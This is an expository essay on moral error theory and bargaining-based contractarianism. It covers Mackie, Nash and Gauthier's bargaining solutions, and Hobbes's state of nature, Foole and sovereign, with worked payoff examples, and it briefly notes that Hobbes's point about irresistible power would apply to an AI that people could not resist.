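# Invented morality: what bargaining for mutual advantage can put in place of moral facts, for people and for AI

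## Moral error theory and how a bargain is modelled

Moral error theory is a view in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean and whether any of them are true. Error theorists hold that a sentence such as "stealing is wrong" is an attempt to state a fact that would bind people whatever they wanted, and that there are no such facts. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known defence of this view in his 1977 book *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*. As the subtitle suggests, even if nobody can discover right and wrong, people might still make rules of conduct that each of them has reason to want. Some philosophers and economists have developed this idea using bargaining theory, which models what self-interested parties would agree to and how much each would gain.

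### What error theorists deny

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares moral error theory to atheism. An atheist thinks people who say "God exists" are trying to state a truth but fail because there is no God. An error theorist thinks people who say "stealing is wrong" fail in the same way, because there are no moral facts. Noncognitivists, by contrast, think moral sentences aren't attempts to state truths. A. J. Ayer, for example, thought "stealing money is wrong" amounted to saying "stealing money!" in a disapproving tone. Non-objectivists think moral facts exist but depend on us, as a diamond's price does, unlike the fact that it is made of carbon.

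Kalf (2018) explains in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory* that a moral property would have to exist prior to anyone's valuing, preferring or choosing, and would also have to give people a reason to act. Mackie thought that nothing does both. An everyday "ought", such as "you ought to leave now if you want to catch the train", does not require such a property. The traveller's desire and the timetable together supply the reason, which lapses if the traveller stops wanting to catch the train. An error theorist can therefore still believe that people want things, that some actions get them what they want, and that they make agreements and often have good reason to, but must give up the belief that some reasons would survive the loss of every desire behind them.

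Moral error theory doesn't imply that everything is permitted. In *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, Berker argues that the label "error theory" is no longer used as Mackie used it, and points out that the view it now names rules out moral permission along with moral requirement. "Torture is permissible" is therefore no more true than "torture is wrong". Philosophers also disagree about whether moral sentences are false or neither true nor false, but the answer doesn't affect anything about bargaining.

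Finlay (2008) raises a more serious objection in *The error in the error theory*. He agrees with Mackie that nothing has authority over people regardless of what they care about, and denies that moral talk depends on such authority. For centuries almost everyone believed water was an element, but that didn't make everything they said about water false. In the same way, he argues, people may mistakenly believe in absolute moral authority without that belief being part of what "wrong" means. Moral claims are relative to ends that speakers mostly share and so leave unsaid, much as a rugby captain in a huddle doesn't preface each instruction with "if we want to score". If Finlay is right, many ordinary moral judgements are true. But they still don't rationally bind anyone who doesn't share those ends, so he and Mackie face much the same question about how far rules can rest on what people want.

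### What to do with moral talk afterwards

If Mackie is right that all moral judgements are false, should people keep calling things wrong? Treating this as a moral question would be circular, and Jaquet (2020), in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, treats it as a prudential question about what it would be in our interest to do with these judgements.

Abolitionists would drop moral judgements. They think moralising inflames disputes and makes compromise harder, and that people would settle practical questions more easily without it. Fictionalists would keep moral talk as a kind of make-believe, because they think someone absorbed in the fiction that cheating is wrong will resist temptation better than someone who works out each time whether to cheat. Conservationists would go further and keep the moral beliefs themselves, setting error theory aside when they are not doing philosophy.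 The remaining option is to replace moral judgements with something that can be true. Kalf illustrates it with the word "witch". There are no witches, because no woman has supernatural powers. But if we decided that from tomorrow the word will apply to marginalised women who wear black, there would be witches, even though only the word's meaning had changed.

A bargaining theory fits most naturally here. "Stealing is wrong" becomes, roughly, "stealing breaks a rule that each of us does better by accepting, provided the others accept it too". That is a claim about interests and consequences, and for some rules now in force it may well turn out false. Kalf reads Mackie himself as a replacer, whose aim was to rebuild moral concepts so that they serve mutually beneficial cooperation. Negotiation can also go with keeping moral beliefs. Eriksson and Olson find conservationism the most promising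 of the existing answers but think it leaves questions open, and to answer them they add negotiationism, on which people negotiate over the norms they are to live by. (A fictionalist could use a bargaining theory as well, to decide what the fiction should contain.)

Jaquet argues that replacing moral judgements with beliefs about non-moral facts is really a way of abolishing them. He may be right, but the label matters less than how the two differ. Moral judgements were supposed to have authority over a thief even when he stood to gain by stealing, whereas the beliefs that replace them give him a reason not to steal only if he does better with a rule against stealing than without one. A bargaining theorist therefore has to show that he does, or accept that the theory doesn't cover him.

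### Contractarianism and contractualism

Philosophers have based morality on agreement in two different ways. Contractarians, such as David Gauthier and the economist James Buchanan, follow Thomas Hobbes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, they start from people who mainly pursue their own interests, and who accept limits on their conduct because each is vulnerable to the others and can gain by cooperating. Contractualists, such as John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon, follow Immanuel Kant. They start from respect for persons and look for rules that people could justify to one another as equals.

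An error theorist can't start from the contractualist's premise that persons deserve equal respect, because that is the kind of claim in doubt. Someone who cares about being able to justify herself to others has a reason to live by contractualist rules, but only as far as she cares. Contractarians need only the desires that people already have. Most of them treat reasons as subjective, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* suggests that some, including Gauthier and the game theorist Ken Binmore, may do so because they are sceptical about moral reasons in general.

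This economy has a drawback, which Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage". If the parties bargain from positions set by their existing power, the terms will reflect that power. A theorist can require a fair starting point instead, but then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the fairness comes from outside the agreement, and it is no longer clear what the agreement adds. Another old objection, associated with Ronald Dworkin, is that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. For an error theorist this seems right, because a bargain that nobody made does not bind anyone. But the model can still identify terms that people in a given position would have reason to accept.

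*Resource-rational contractualism*, a theory of moral psychology by Levine, Chater and colleagues, uses "contractualist" for whatever rational bargainers would agree to. Philosophers would call that "contractarian".

### The prisoner's dilemma

People may break a rule even though they are all better off when everyone follows it. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a deal for confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also has a version about trade, which suits this subject better.

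Rose has a red cap and Bill has a blue one, and each would prefer the other's. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 2, and both together at 3. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it, without knowing what the other will do. Rose's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bill gives | Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rose gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Rose keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

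If Bill gives, Rose gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Bill keeps, she gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for her either way, and the same reasoning applies to Bill. So both keep and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by giving. Mutual keeping is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

Any numbers will do as long as they keep the same order. From best to worst for a player, the outcomes are cheating a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual cheating, and being the lone cooperator. In the cap game, the giver also loses 1 and the receiver gains 2, whatever the other player does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier gave the game a central place in moral philosophy because each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as that player loses by cooperating.

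Agreeing to a swap doesn't help Rose and Bill by itself, because they still face the same payoffs afterwards. Contractarians therefore need to explain why people keep agreements as well as which agreements they would make. The bargaining models below deal only with the terms, and assume that the parties will carry out whatever they agree on.

### The bargaining problem

John Nash set out the basic model in 1950. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) restates the two-party version, which consists of a region and a point on a graph. The region, called the feasible set, contains every pair of payoffs that some agreement could produce. The point, called the disagreement point, is the pair of payoffs that results if the talks fail.

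The payoffs are utilities in the technical sense, which means numbers chosen so that a party always prefers the gamble with the higher average. If Rose doesn't care whether she gets some outcome for certain or a coin toss between outcomes worth 0 and 10, the certain outcome is worth 5 to her. The zero and the unit of each party's scale are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, so "Rose 6, Bill 8" does not mean that Bill does better than Rose. Since the parties can also agree to toss a coin between two agreements, the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

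Both parties must consent to an agreement, but either can bring about disagreement alone, as Kıbrıs (2008) stresses in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Neither will therefore accept less than their disagreement payoff, and much of what people call bargaining power enters the model through that payoff. Levine and colleagues give the example of a labour dispute, in which management can get better terms if it can easily hire other workers, and workers can do so if they can easily find other jobs.

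The disagreement point, which is what each party gets if talks fail, is easily confused with the no-interaction baseline, which is what each would have had if they had never met. Suppose a farmer's upstream neighbour has dammed the river. The farmer gets no water if talks fail, but would have had the whole stream if the neighbour had never arrived. Measured from the disagreement point, any trickle through the dam is a gain, so a deal for a trickle is to the advantage of both. Gauthier's Lockean proviso, which forbids bettering one's position by worsening another's before the bargain begins, is an attempt to stop advantages like the dam from counting.

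Which feasible agreement will the parties choose, or which should they? There are three main answers.

The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. The product is small when either gain is small, so lopsided deals score low. This differs from maximizing the total gain. Levine and colleagues imagine ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but leaves the first with no reason to agree. The Nash solution gives each person five tokens.

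Nash derived the rule from four axioms. The outcome should be efficient, meaning that no alternative would benefit one party without hurting the other. If the problem looks the same from both sides, the payoffs should be equal. Changing the zero or the units of either party's utility should not change the agreement. And removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change the agreement either.

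Kıbrıs gives a short proof that only the Nash rule satisfies all four axioms. Kıbrıs first rescales the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the Nash solution is (1, 1). Every feasible point must then lie on or below the line where the payoffs add up to 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards any point above the line would raise the product of the payoffs. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric region under that line, where symmetry and efficiency leave (1, 1) as the only choice. By the last axiom, removing the extra options leaves that choice unchanged. Roth showed that an axiom of individual rationality can replace efficiency without altering the result.

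Gauthier's rule is minimax relative concession. A party's maximum is the most it could get while the other does no worse than under disagreement. Its relative concession is the amount it gives up from that maximum, divided by the most it could have gained over disagreement. The rule selects the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. With two parties, this makes the concessions equal and gives the solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. They replaced Nash's axiom about disappearing options with the requirement that a party never lose when the set of options grows without changing the other party's best possible outcome. Nash's rule sometimes violates this requirement.

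The egalitarian solution is the best agreement that gives both parties the same gain over the disagreement point (or, in its weighted form, gains in a fixed ratio). Unlike the other two rules, it guarantees that nobody loses when the feasible set expands. But equal gains are meaningful only if Rose's units of utility can be compared with Bill's, and the utilities themselves don't determine an exchange rate. Binmore, who favours the rule, looks to social evolution for one.

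Kıbrıs notes that one can read any of these rules as either a prediction of what bargainers will do or a recommendation to an arbitrator. An error theorist has to be careful with recommendations, because adopting an axiom only because it seems fair reintroduces a moral premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Thrasher criticizes even symmetry as a substantive constraint that contractarians aren't entitled to.

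One advantage of the Nash solution is that it has some support as a prediction. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of haggling, two players take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and delay leaves both worse off. As the players become more patient, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

Under the Nash solution, a party that is more averse to risk gets less. Kıbrıs models talks between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff that the candidate will charge on European goods, on a scale from 0 to 1. When neither side minds risk, the Nash tariff is 1/2. When the candidate becomes more averse to risk, it falls to 1/3 (or 0.38 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule). A party that is afraid of losing the deal therefore has good reason to hide its fear.

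### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, Rose and Bill are negotiating over a joint project. The feasible payoffs fill the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (10, 0), (6, 8) and (0, 8), with Rose's payoff first. The bargaining mostly concerns the slanted edge from (6, 8) to (10, 0), where each unit Rose gives up brings Bill two, so if Rose gets x, Bill gets 20 − 2x.

When the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash solution is the corner (6, 8), because the product x(20 − 2x) shrinks as x rises from 6. Minimax relative concession requires the payoffs to be in the same ratio as the most each player could gain, which is 10 for Rose and 8 for Bill. This gives about (7.14, 5.71), where each concedes 2/7 of the possible gain. The egalitarian rule requires x = 20 − 2x, giving about (6.67, 6.67).

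Small changes to the example show how the rules differ. Suppose a regulation forbids any deal that gives Rose more than 8. All three rules already gave her less than that, and the Nash and egalitarian solutions don't change. Minimax relative concession now gives (6.67, 6.67), because Rose's maximum has fallen and she has less to concede from. Nash's rule and Gauthier's differ mainly over whether deals that nobody was going to sign should affect the terms. Now suppose instead that we measure Bill's utility in units half the size, so that all his numbers double. The Nash and minimax rules each select the same agreement as before. The egalitarian rule selects (8, 8), which is (8, 4) in the old units, so Bill loses 2.67 old units just because the units changed.

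Suppose the disagreement point in the original figures moves to (4, 0), perhaps because somebody else has offered Rose a deal worth 4. The project and what Bill can bring to it are unchanged. The Nash product becomes (x − 4)(20 − 2x), which is largest at x = 7. Rose's greatest possible gain is now 6 and Bill's is still 8, and each gets 60 per cent of their greatest possible gain at (7.6, 4.8). Their gains are equal at (8, 4), where each gains 4.

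| Rule | Disagreement at (0, 0) | Disagreement at (4, 0) | Bill's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 8) | (7, 6) | 2 |
| Minimax relative concession | (7.14, 5.71) | (7.6, 4.8) | 0.91 |
| Egalitarian | (6.67, 6.67) | (8, 4) | 2.67 |

Bill loses under all three rules, although what he can contribute hasn't changed. He loses most under the egalitarian rule, because it equalizes what the parties gain beyond the disagreement point, so Rose keeps all of her head start.

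The calculation does not depend on how Rose got her 4. Suppose she had no outside offer, and instead got it by fencing off land on which Bill would have made 5 for himself if they had never met. The Nash solution still gives him 6. Minimax relative concession, applied from (4, 0), gives him 4.8 and the egalitarian rule gives him 4, both less than the 5 he would have made without her. He would still accept either deal, because refusing would leave him with nothing.

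## Hobbes: keeping agreements where no morality exists beforehand

Bargaining models assume that the parties will keep their agreement. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked why anyone would, if nothing forces them to and no moral rule exists yet. He published his answer in *Leviathan* in 1651, after almost a decade of civil war.

Hobbes wasn't an error theorist, though much of what he believed about morality would suit one. He thought "good" and "evil" were names for what people want and dislike, which differs from person to person. He defined injustice as breaking a covenant, so nothing can be unjust until people have made one. But on this definition it is true that someone who breaks a valid covenant acts unjustly, which an error theorist would deny. Mackie later drew on Hobbes for his own account of morality as a device for living together.

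### The state of nature

In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes people who live without any power strong enough to keep them all in awe. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but they are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. So everyone has similar hopes of getting what they want, and two people who want something they can't share become enemies.

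Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, "diffidence" (distrust) makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack over what seems to be a slight, even a word or a smile. Distrust matters most to the argument, because it can make people fight even when they would rather live in peace. A man who plants and builds can expect others to band together and take his crops, and perhaps his life. A few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and those who only defend themselves won't survive long as the conquerors grow stronger. Hobbes concludes that the most reasonable way to be safe is "Anticipation", or overpowering others before they become a threat.

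A little distrust can be enough to make striking first the better choice. Suppose two neighbours each get 10 if both hold back. If one strikes while the other waits, the attacker gets 8 and the victim 0. If both strike, each gets 4. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is best for each neighbour if the other will hold back too. But striking is better for a neighbour who thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will strike. Each also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which is a further reason for fear.

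Hobbes uses "war" to mean a period in which people are known to be ready to fight, whether or not they are fighting, just as bad weather is more than a shower or two. People farm, build and trade little in such a period because they can't count on keeping the proceeds. Hobbes describes their life as "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short".

Hobbes doesn't think the whole world was ever like this, but he cites peoples in America who, he claims, had no government beyond small families, and how people behave in civil wars. He points out that his readers lock their doors at night and their chests against their children and servants, although they have laws and officers to protect them. Kings are an awkward example for him because they have no common power over them and keep their weapons pointed at one another, yet he admits that their subjects can still work and avoid the misery he describes.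 Lacking an enforcer seems less disastrous for parties that can defend themselves while they sleep.

### The laws of nature

Everyone in this condition has what Hobbes calls the right of nature, the liberty to do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive. It extends to everything, "even to one anothers body". It is a right only in a weak sense, because nobody else has a duty to respect it.

In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes defines a law of nature as a rule discovered by reason that forbids people to do what would destroy their lives. The first law is to seek peace where there is hope of getting it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to give up the right to all things if others will do so too, and to be content with as much liberty against them as one would allow them in return. The third is to keep covenants. Hobbes derives nineteen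 laws in all, including showing gratitude, forgiving those who repent, and letting someone impartial settle disputes.

Hobbes's laws of nature are advice for people who want to live, which he thinks nearly everyone does. Someone who wants to live ought to seek peace, just as someone who wants to catch a train ought to leave in time. In *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, he says the laws always bind people to want peace, but bind them to act peaceably only when it is safe, because someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would make himself a prey to others.

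This causes trouble for any agreement that the parties don't carry out on the spot. Hobbes calls such an agreement a covenant if one party has to trust the other to perform later. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger, and so he "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". In the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion therefore voids a covenant of mutual trust, provided that something new caused the suspicion. A fear that a party already had when he promised doesn't excuse him from performing.

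### The Foole

Hobbes then imagines an opponent, the Foole, who says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice. But he argues that because everyone is responsible for their own preservation and contentment, it is not unreasonable for them to break a covenant when doing so benefits them. His strongest example is a breach that wins a man a kingdom, and with it enough power to ignore what anyone else thinks of him.

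Hobbes begins his reply by setting aside promises that neither side has any security for, which he doesn't count as covenants. He defends keeping an agreement only where the other party has already done so, or where some power can compel the parties to keep it. In the cap-swapping game, suppose Bill has handed over his cap. Rose now gets 3 if she keeps both caps and 2 if she hands hers over. Hobbes thinks she should still hand it over.

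Hobbes's first argument is that we should judge a choice by what could be foreseen. If an action tends towards a man's destruction, a lucky accident that saves him doesn't make it reasonable. His second argument is that nobody can survive in the state of nature without allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Allies will take him in, or keep him, only by mistake, and he can't reasonably count on their mistakes. For the same reason, Hobbes thinks a man shouldn't rebel to gain a throne. He can't reasonably expect to succeed, and if he did succeed, he would teach others to overthrow him in the same way.

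This is a good argument against breaking covenants openly or often. But suppose a dying traveller gives a stranger a purse and pays him to deliver it to the traveller's daughter, who doesn't know it exists. The traveller has done his part, so Hobbes's reply covers this case. If the stranger keeps the purse, he declares nothing to anyone. Even if exclusion would be a loss a thousand times greater than the value of the purse, he gains on average by keeping it when the chance of discovery is below one in a thousand.

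People often take small risks with their lives for modest gains, so it would be a weak answer for Hobbes to say that exclusion means death and that no purse is worth any risk of death. A better answer would be that people are bad at judging which secrets will stay secret, so it is safer to keep covenants by habit. That is probably true of most real temptations, but it doesn't give the stranger a reason to deliver this purse if he has judged the risk correctly. Gauthier later tried to solve this problem by asking which dispositions it is rational to have, instead of which single acts benefit the person.

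Hobbes's reply also seems to conflict with his warning against performing first, because the first party should have nothing to fear if the second always has good reason to perform. The two are consistent if people often fail to do what is in their interest. Rose may have good reason to hand over her cap but keep it out of greed. A sovereign is then needed partly to make people do what was already in their interest.

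### Does duty come from self-interest alone?

The Foole is hard to refute because he and Hobbes agree about so much. According to *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head*, the Foole uses Hobbes's own principle of self-interest to deny that justice exists, and their views differ very little. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, notes that Hobbes is paraphrasing a psalm in which the fool says there is no God, and that Hobbes was open to the same charges.

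Scholars have long disagreed about whether Hobbes based duty on anything besides self-interest. Thomas Nagel argued that he did not, and that what Hobbes calls obligation is therefore not moral obligation in the usual sense. A. E. Taylor and Howard Warrender argued that the laws of nature oblige people because God commands them, whatever motive people have for obeying.

Both sides can quote the end of *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, where Hobbes writes that people are wrong to call these rules laws, because they are only "Theoremes" about how to preserve oneself. He then adds that they are properly laws if we consider them as the word of God. Hobbes also hints at other grounds. He compares injustice to self-contradiction, because the person who breaks a covenant undoes what he voluntarily did. He also describes a person who would scorn to owe his comfort to fraud. Such a person would deliver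 the purse, but Hobbes thinks there are too few of them to rely on.

The religious reading would give the stranger a reason to deliver the purse, since God would know. But that reason may still rest on self-interest and power, because Hobbes derives God's right to rule from his irresistible power. An error theorist can't appeal to divine authority, and charging the stranger with inconsistency doesn't give him a reason to care about being consistent. Without an appeal to God or consistency, Hobbes has no answer to a breach that is safe, profitable and secret.

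### What the sovereign changes

Hobbes writes in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth* that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". Small groups can't provide security, because a few extra fighters on the other side could defeat them. Large crowds can't either if their members all follow their own judgement. His solution is for each person to agree with everyone else to hand over the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, provided the others do the same.

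The sovereign must threaten a punishment greater than what people expect to gain by breaking their covenants. In the cap game, keeping one's cap is always worth 1 more than giving it, so any certain penalty above 1 is enough. With a penalty of 2, the payoffs become:

| | Bill gives | Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rose gives | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Rose keeps | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Giving is now better for each player whatever the other does, and the only equilibrium is the swap that both wanted. As long as both believe that cheating will be punished, neither cheats and the penalty is never imposed. If the sovereign catches only one cheat in four, the penalty has to be 8 to keep the expected penalty the same. The traveller's purse remains a problem, because a sovereign can't punish a breach that nobody discovers.

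It is unclear how enforcement could start, since people have to make the covenant that creates the enforcer before there is one. Perhaps each person obeys because they expect the others to. Even the weakest person could kill the sovereign, whose strength is mostly other people's willingness to act for him. But if people obey because of what they expect from each other, some agreements must be able to hold, at least for a while, on expectations alone.

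The sovereign also creates a new danger. In *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, Hobbes explains that subjects covenant with one another and not with the sovereign, so he has no covenant to break. Even if he had made promises, no judge could decide whether he had kept them. Each subject has authorised everything the sovereign does, so he can commit "Iniquity", but never injustice. Those who voted against him must also accept him, or remain in a state of war in which anyone may destroy them without injustice.

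Hobbes considers the objection that this leaves subjects at the mercy of their ruler's passions. He answers that nothing a ruler does to the people in general is as bad as civil war, and that rulers have reason to keep their subjects strong because their own strength depends on them. In *Of Dominion Paternall and Despoticall* he adds that anyone who wants to limit a sovereign must submit to a greater power that can do so.

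How much a sovereign can take depends on how bad the disagreement point is. If Rose and Bill could each hold on to a cap worth 1 without a sovereign, he could take up to 1 from each of them before they would be better off without him. In the state of nature that Hobbes describes, they couldn't count on keeping any caps at all, so he could take nearly 2. The worse anarchy is, the worse a government can be and still be to everyone's advantage. A ruler may gain from a prosperous population, but that gives him little reason to spare a particular subject he wants to get rid of. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes accepts that when King David had the innocent Uriah killed, he wronged God but did Uriah no injury, which implies that David wronged nobody if there is no God.

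Subjects keep some liberties. They may resist anyone who comes to kill them, even if the sentence is just, and may refuse an order to kill themselves. But nobody may use force against the sovereign to defend someone else, innocent or guilty, so in most cases the condemned person has to resist alone. Subjects are obliged to obey only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

### When one side is far stronger

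Rough equality gives everyone a reason to want peace, and it also makes the terms of peace equal. Hobbes's ninth law requires people to acknowledge one another as equals. He adds that even if they are not equal by nature, people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so others must grant those terms. The tenth law forbids anyone to reserve a right that he wouldn't allow to everyone else. The argument for both laws, which resemble principles of fairness, is that people who can hold out for equal terms will do so. Holding out is easier because, before there is a government, only battle reveals who is stronger.

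Hobbes thinks that people who can't hold out for better terms are still bound by promises they make from fear. A prisoner who promises a ransom for his life has to pay it, and a weaker prince has to keep a disadvantageous peace unless some new and just cause of fear arises. Even a promise of money to a thief binds the victim until the civil law releases him. The prisoner has received his life in exchange, which is a large gain over the disagreement point. Compared with the no-interaction baseline, he has only lost, because he would have kept both his life and his money if he had never met his captor.

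Hobbes argues that a prisoner's promise to pay for his release is binding even though he made it out of fear. People also set up a sovereign out of fear, so if fear made covenants void, no subject would have to obey. But people who choose a sovereign fear one another, whereas the prisoner fears the man who profits from his promise. A rule could void promises extorted by the person they benefit and leave the chosen sovereign's authority intact. A better argument for Hobbes's view is that a captor may kill a prisoner whose promises are worthless instead of releasing him. But if prisoners reliably pay, taking prisoners becomes more profitable.

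Hobbes also bases a conqueror's authority on agreement. The victor gains dominion over the defeated when they covenant to serve him in return for life and bodily liberty, not through victory alone. A captive in chains has promised nothing, so he may justly escape or even kill his master. Once he promises and the victor trusts him with his liberty, he becomes a servant, and the master may use his goods, his labour and his children as often as he likes. If the servant disobeys and the master kills him, the servant has authorised his own death. Hobbes even supposes that an infant promises obedience to whoever has the power to save or destroy it, though no infant has made such a promise.

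The servant gets his life and freedom from chains, presumably because guards are expensive and a trusted servant is more useful than a chained one. That usefulness is his only remaining bargaining power, and he would lose it if the stronger party didn't need to trust him. In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes writes that if there had been a man of "Power Irresistible", he would have had no reason not to use it to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes uses this to explain God's dominion, but the argument would apply equally to an AI that people had no power to resist. Such a ruler wouldn't need a covenant from anyone, and self-interest alone would give it no reason to offer terms.

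## Mackie: morality as a device for living together

Hobbes's sovereign can punish only the breaches that somebody discovers. Mackie thought people also need checks that work when nobody is watching, and that moral rules and feelings can supply them. He treats morality as a device for living together (Mackie 1977). He thinks its function has stayed much the same, but its rules change with human circumstances, and people are free to change them further.

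### Limited sympathies and limited resources

Mackie takes his statement of the problem from the Oxford philosopher G. J. Warnock, who argued in *The Object of Morality* (1971) that human affairs tend to go badly unless people do something about it. Resources are scarce, and people often lack the information and good sense to use them well. People also have limited sympathies, caring far more about themselves and a few people close to them than about everyone else. Morality can't make resources less scarce, but Mackie thinks its main function is to counteract these limited sympathies, for example by stopping people from stealing from each other.

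David Hume had already explained why limited sympathies and limited resources cause trouble together. If there were plenty of everything, nobody would need what another person had. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they wouldn't need rules about whose grain was whose. Property rules are useful only between these extremes, where nearly everyone lives.

Mackie found a much older version of this account in Plato's *Protagoras*. The sophist Protagoras tells a story in which the first humans lived apart and wild animals killed them. They gathered in cities for protection, but wronged one another so often that they scattered again. Zeus then sent Hermes to give them justice and a sense of shame. A city can leave medicine to a few specialists, but Zeus told Hermes to give these gifts to everyone, because no city would survive if only a few people had them. If we leave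 out the gods, the story is about what people have to be like for their community to last.

Mackie takes from Hobbes the idea that people who are vulnerable to one another need restraints they can count on. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1978, describes the sense of obligation in Mackie's account as an internal counterpart to the sovereign's force. Mackie takes from Hume an account of how such restraints can arise without anyone planning them. Two people rowing a boat fall into a common rhythm without any promises, because each stroke is useful only if the other person rows too. Hume thought property began similarly, as people learned from experience that leaving others' possessions alone was worthwhile if others did the same.

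Mackie's device has to work for people as they are, and he doesn't expect them to become much less selfish. He thinks universal love is impracticable as a morality because "a large element of selfishness" (quoted in Moral Apologetics' summary of John Hare's *God's Command*) is an ineradicable part of human nature.

### Two soldiers at neighbouring posts

Mackie illustrates the problem with two soldiers, Tom and Dan, holding neighbouring posts against an enemy attack. If both stay, they have a fair chance of holding out. If both run, the enemy breaks through and they are more likely to die. But if only one runs, he has the best chance of surviving, because the other delays the enemy, and the man who stays will probably be killed.

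This is a prisoner's dilemma like the cap game. Suppose the soldiers' chances of survival are as follows, with Tom's first. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

| | Dan stays | Dan runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tom stays | 70%, 70% | 20%, 90% |
| Tom runs | 90%, 20% | 40%, 40% |

Running adds 20 percentage points to Tom's chances whatever Dan does, and the same is true for Dan. If they both care only about surviving, both run, and each has a 40 per cent chance when he could have had 70.

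Each soldier would be safer if an officer chained both to their posts. Mackie thinks a tradition of honour and loyalty can replace the chain, because a soldier who would be ashamed to desert will stay without one. He credits Hobbes and Hume with seeing the practical value of obligation as an "invisible and indeed fictitious tie or bond", a remark that Berker discusses in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*. With these numbers, each man will stay if he minds deserting more than he minds a 20-point fall in his chance of survival.

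Whether Dan stays or runs, Tom is still 20 percentage points less likely to survive if he himself is loyal. He benefits only from Dan's loyalty. So he has good reason to support a tradition that makes both of them loyal, but no reason to become loyal by himself. He would have a reason if Dan could tell what sort of man he is and would stay only with someone who will stay too. Gauthier's theory depends on that possibility. Mackie relies more on upbringing and social pressure, which affect many people at once.

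*The Moral Game* (2011), a blog post that retells the example, points out that cooperation can also be rational when people face the same choice many times, as they do with promises and traffic signals. A shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer loses the customer. But a soldier who is left to die can't retaliate next time, so repetition helps least in a case like Mackie's, where the stakes are highest.

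### Why rules and dispositions?

Mackie distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the broad sense, a person's morality is whatever priorities ultimately guide their life, including their idea of a good life. In the narrow sense, morality is a system of constraints on the pursuit of self-interest that protects other people's interests. Hart lists the essentials it protects: security from violence and deception, the keeping of promises, and respect for property and fair dealing. Brandon, in *The Anthropocentricity of Ethical Norms as an Argument for Subjectivism*, adds that the constraints vary in degree, usually putting family and friends ahead of strangers, and that the system includes the practices people use to teach it.

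Only morality in the narrow sense is supposed to solve the soldiers' problem. Mackie warns against assuming that its demands always come first in deciding what to do. A person may accept that breaking a promise is wrong in the narrow sense and still put something else ahead of keeping the promise, and Mackie doesn't think this involves any mistake about the facts.

Mackie rejects the utilitarian view that, if the aim is to make life go better, people should aim directly at the greatest total happiness. He calls this an "ethic of fantasy", partly because few people could live by it. He would rather, in a phrase Kalf quotes, "trim down moral demands to fit present human capacity". He also objects that utilitarianism allows one person's happiness to replace another's whenever the total goes up, even though people care about particular projects and relationships, and about who gets what. Rights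 protect people from this kind of exchange.

Another reason comes from the purpose of the device, which is to deal with people's limited sympathies. If a rule takes 5 from one person to give 8 to another, the total rises by 3, but the first person only loses. A rule that relies on the loser to be pleased for the winner works only if the problem of limited sympathies has already been solved.

Mackie thinks that even a convinced utilitarian should encourage people to follow firm principles rather than calculate case by case. His reasons, in a passage reproduced on the page *J. L. Mackie*, are that people rarely have the time or information to work out all the consequences of an act, their own interests distort their judgement, and they may be too weak-willed to do what they decide is best. These reasons apply to selfish calculation as well. Drawing on the fictionalist Richard Joyce, Kalf explains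 that would-be cheats misjudge the risks because an immediate profit is more vivid than a later punishment.

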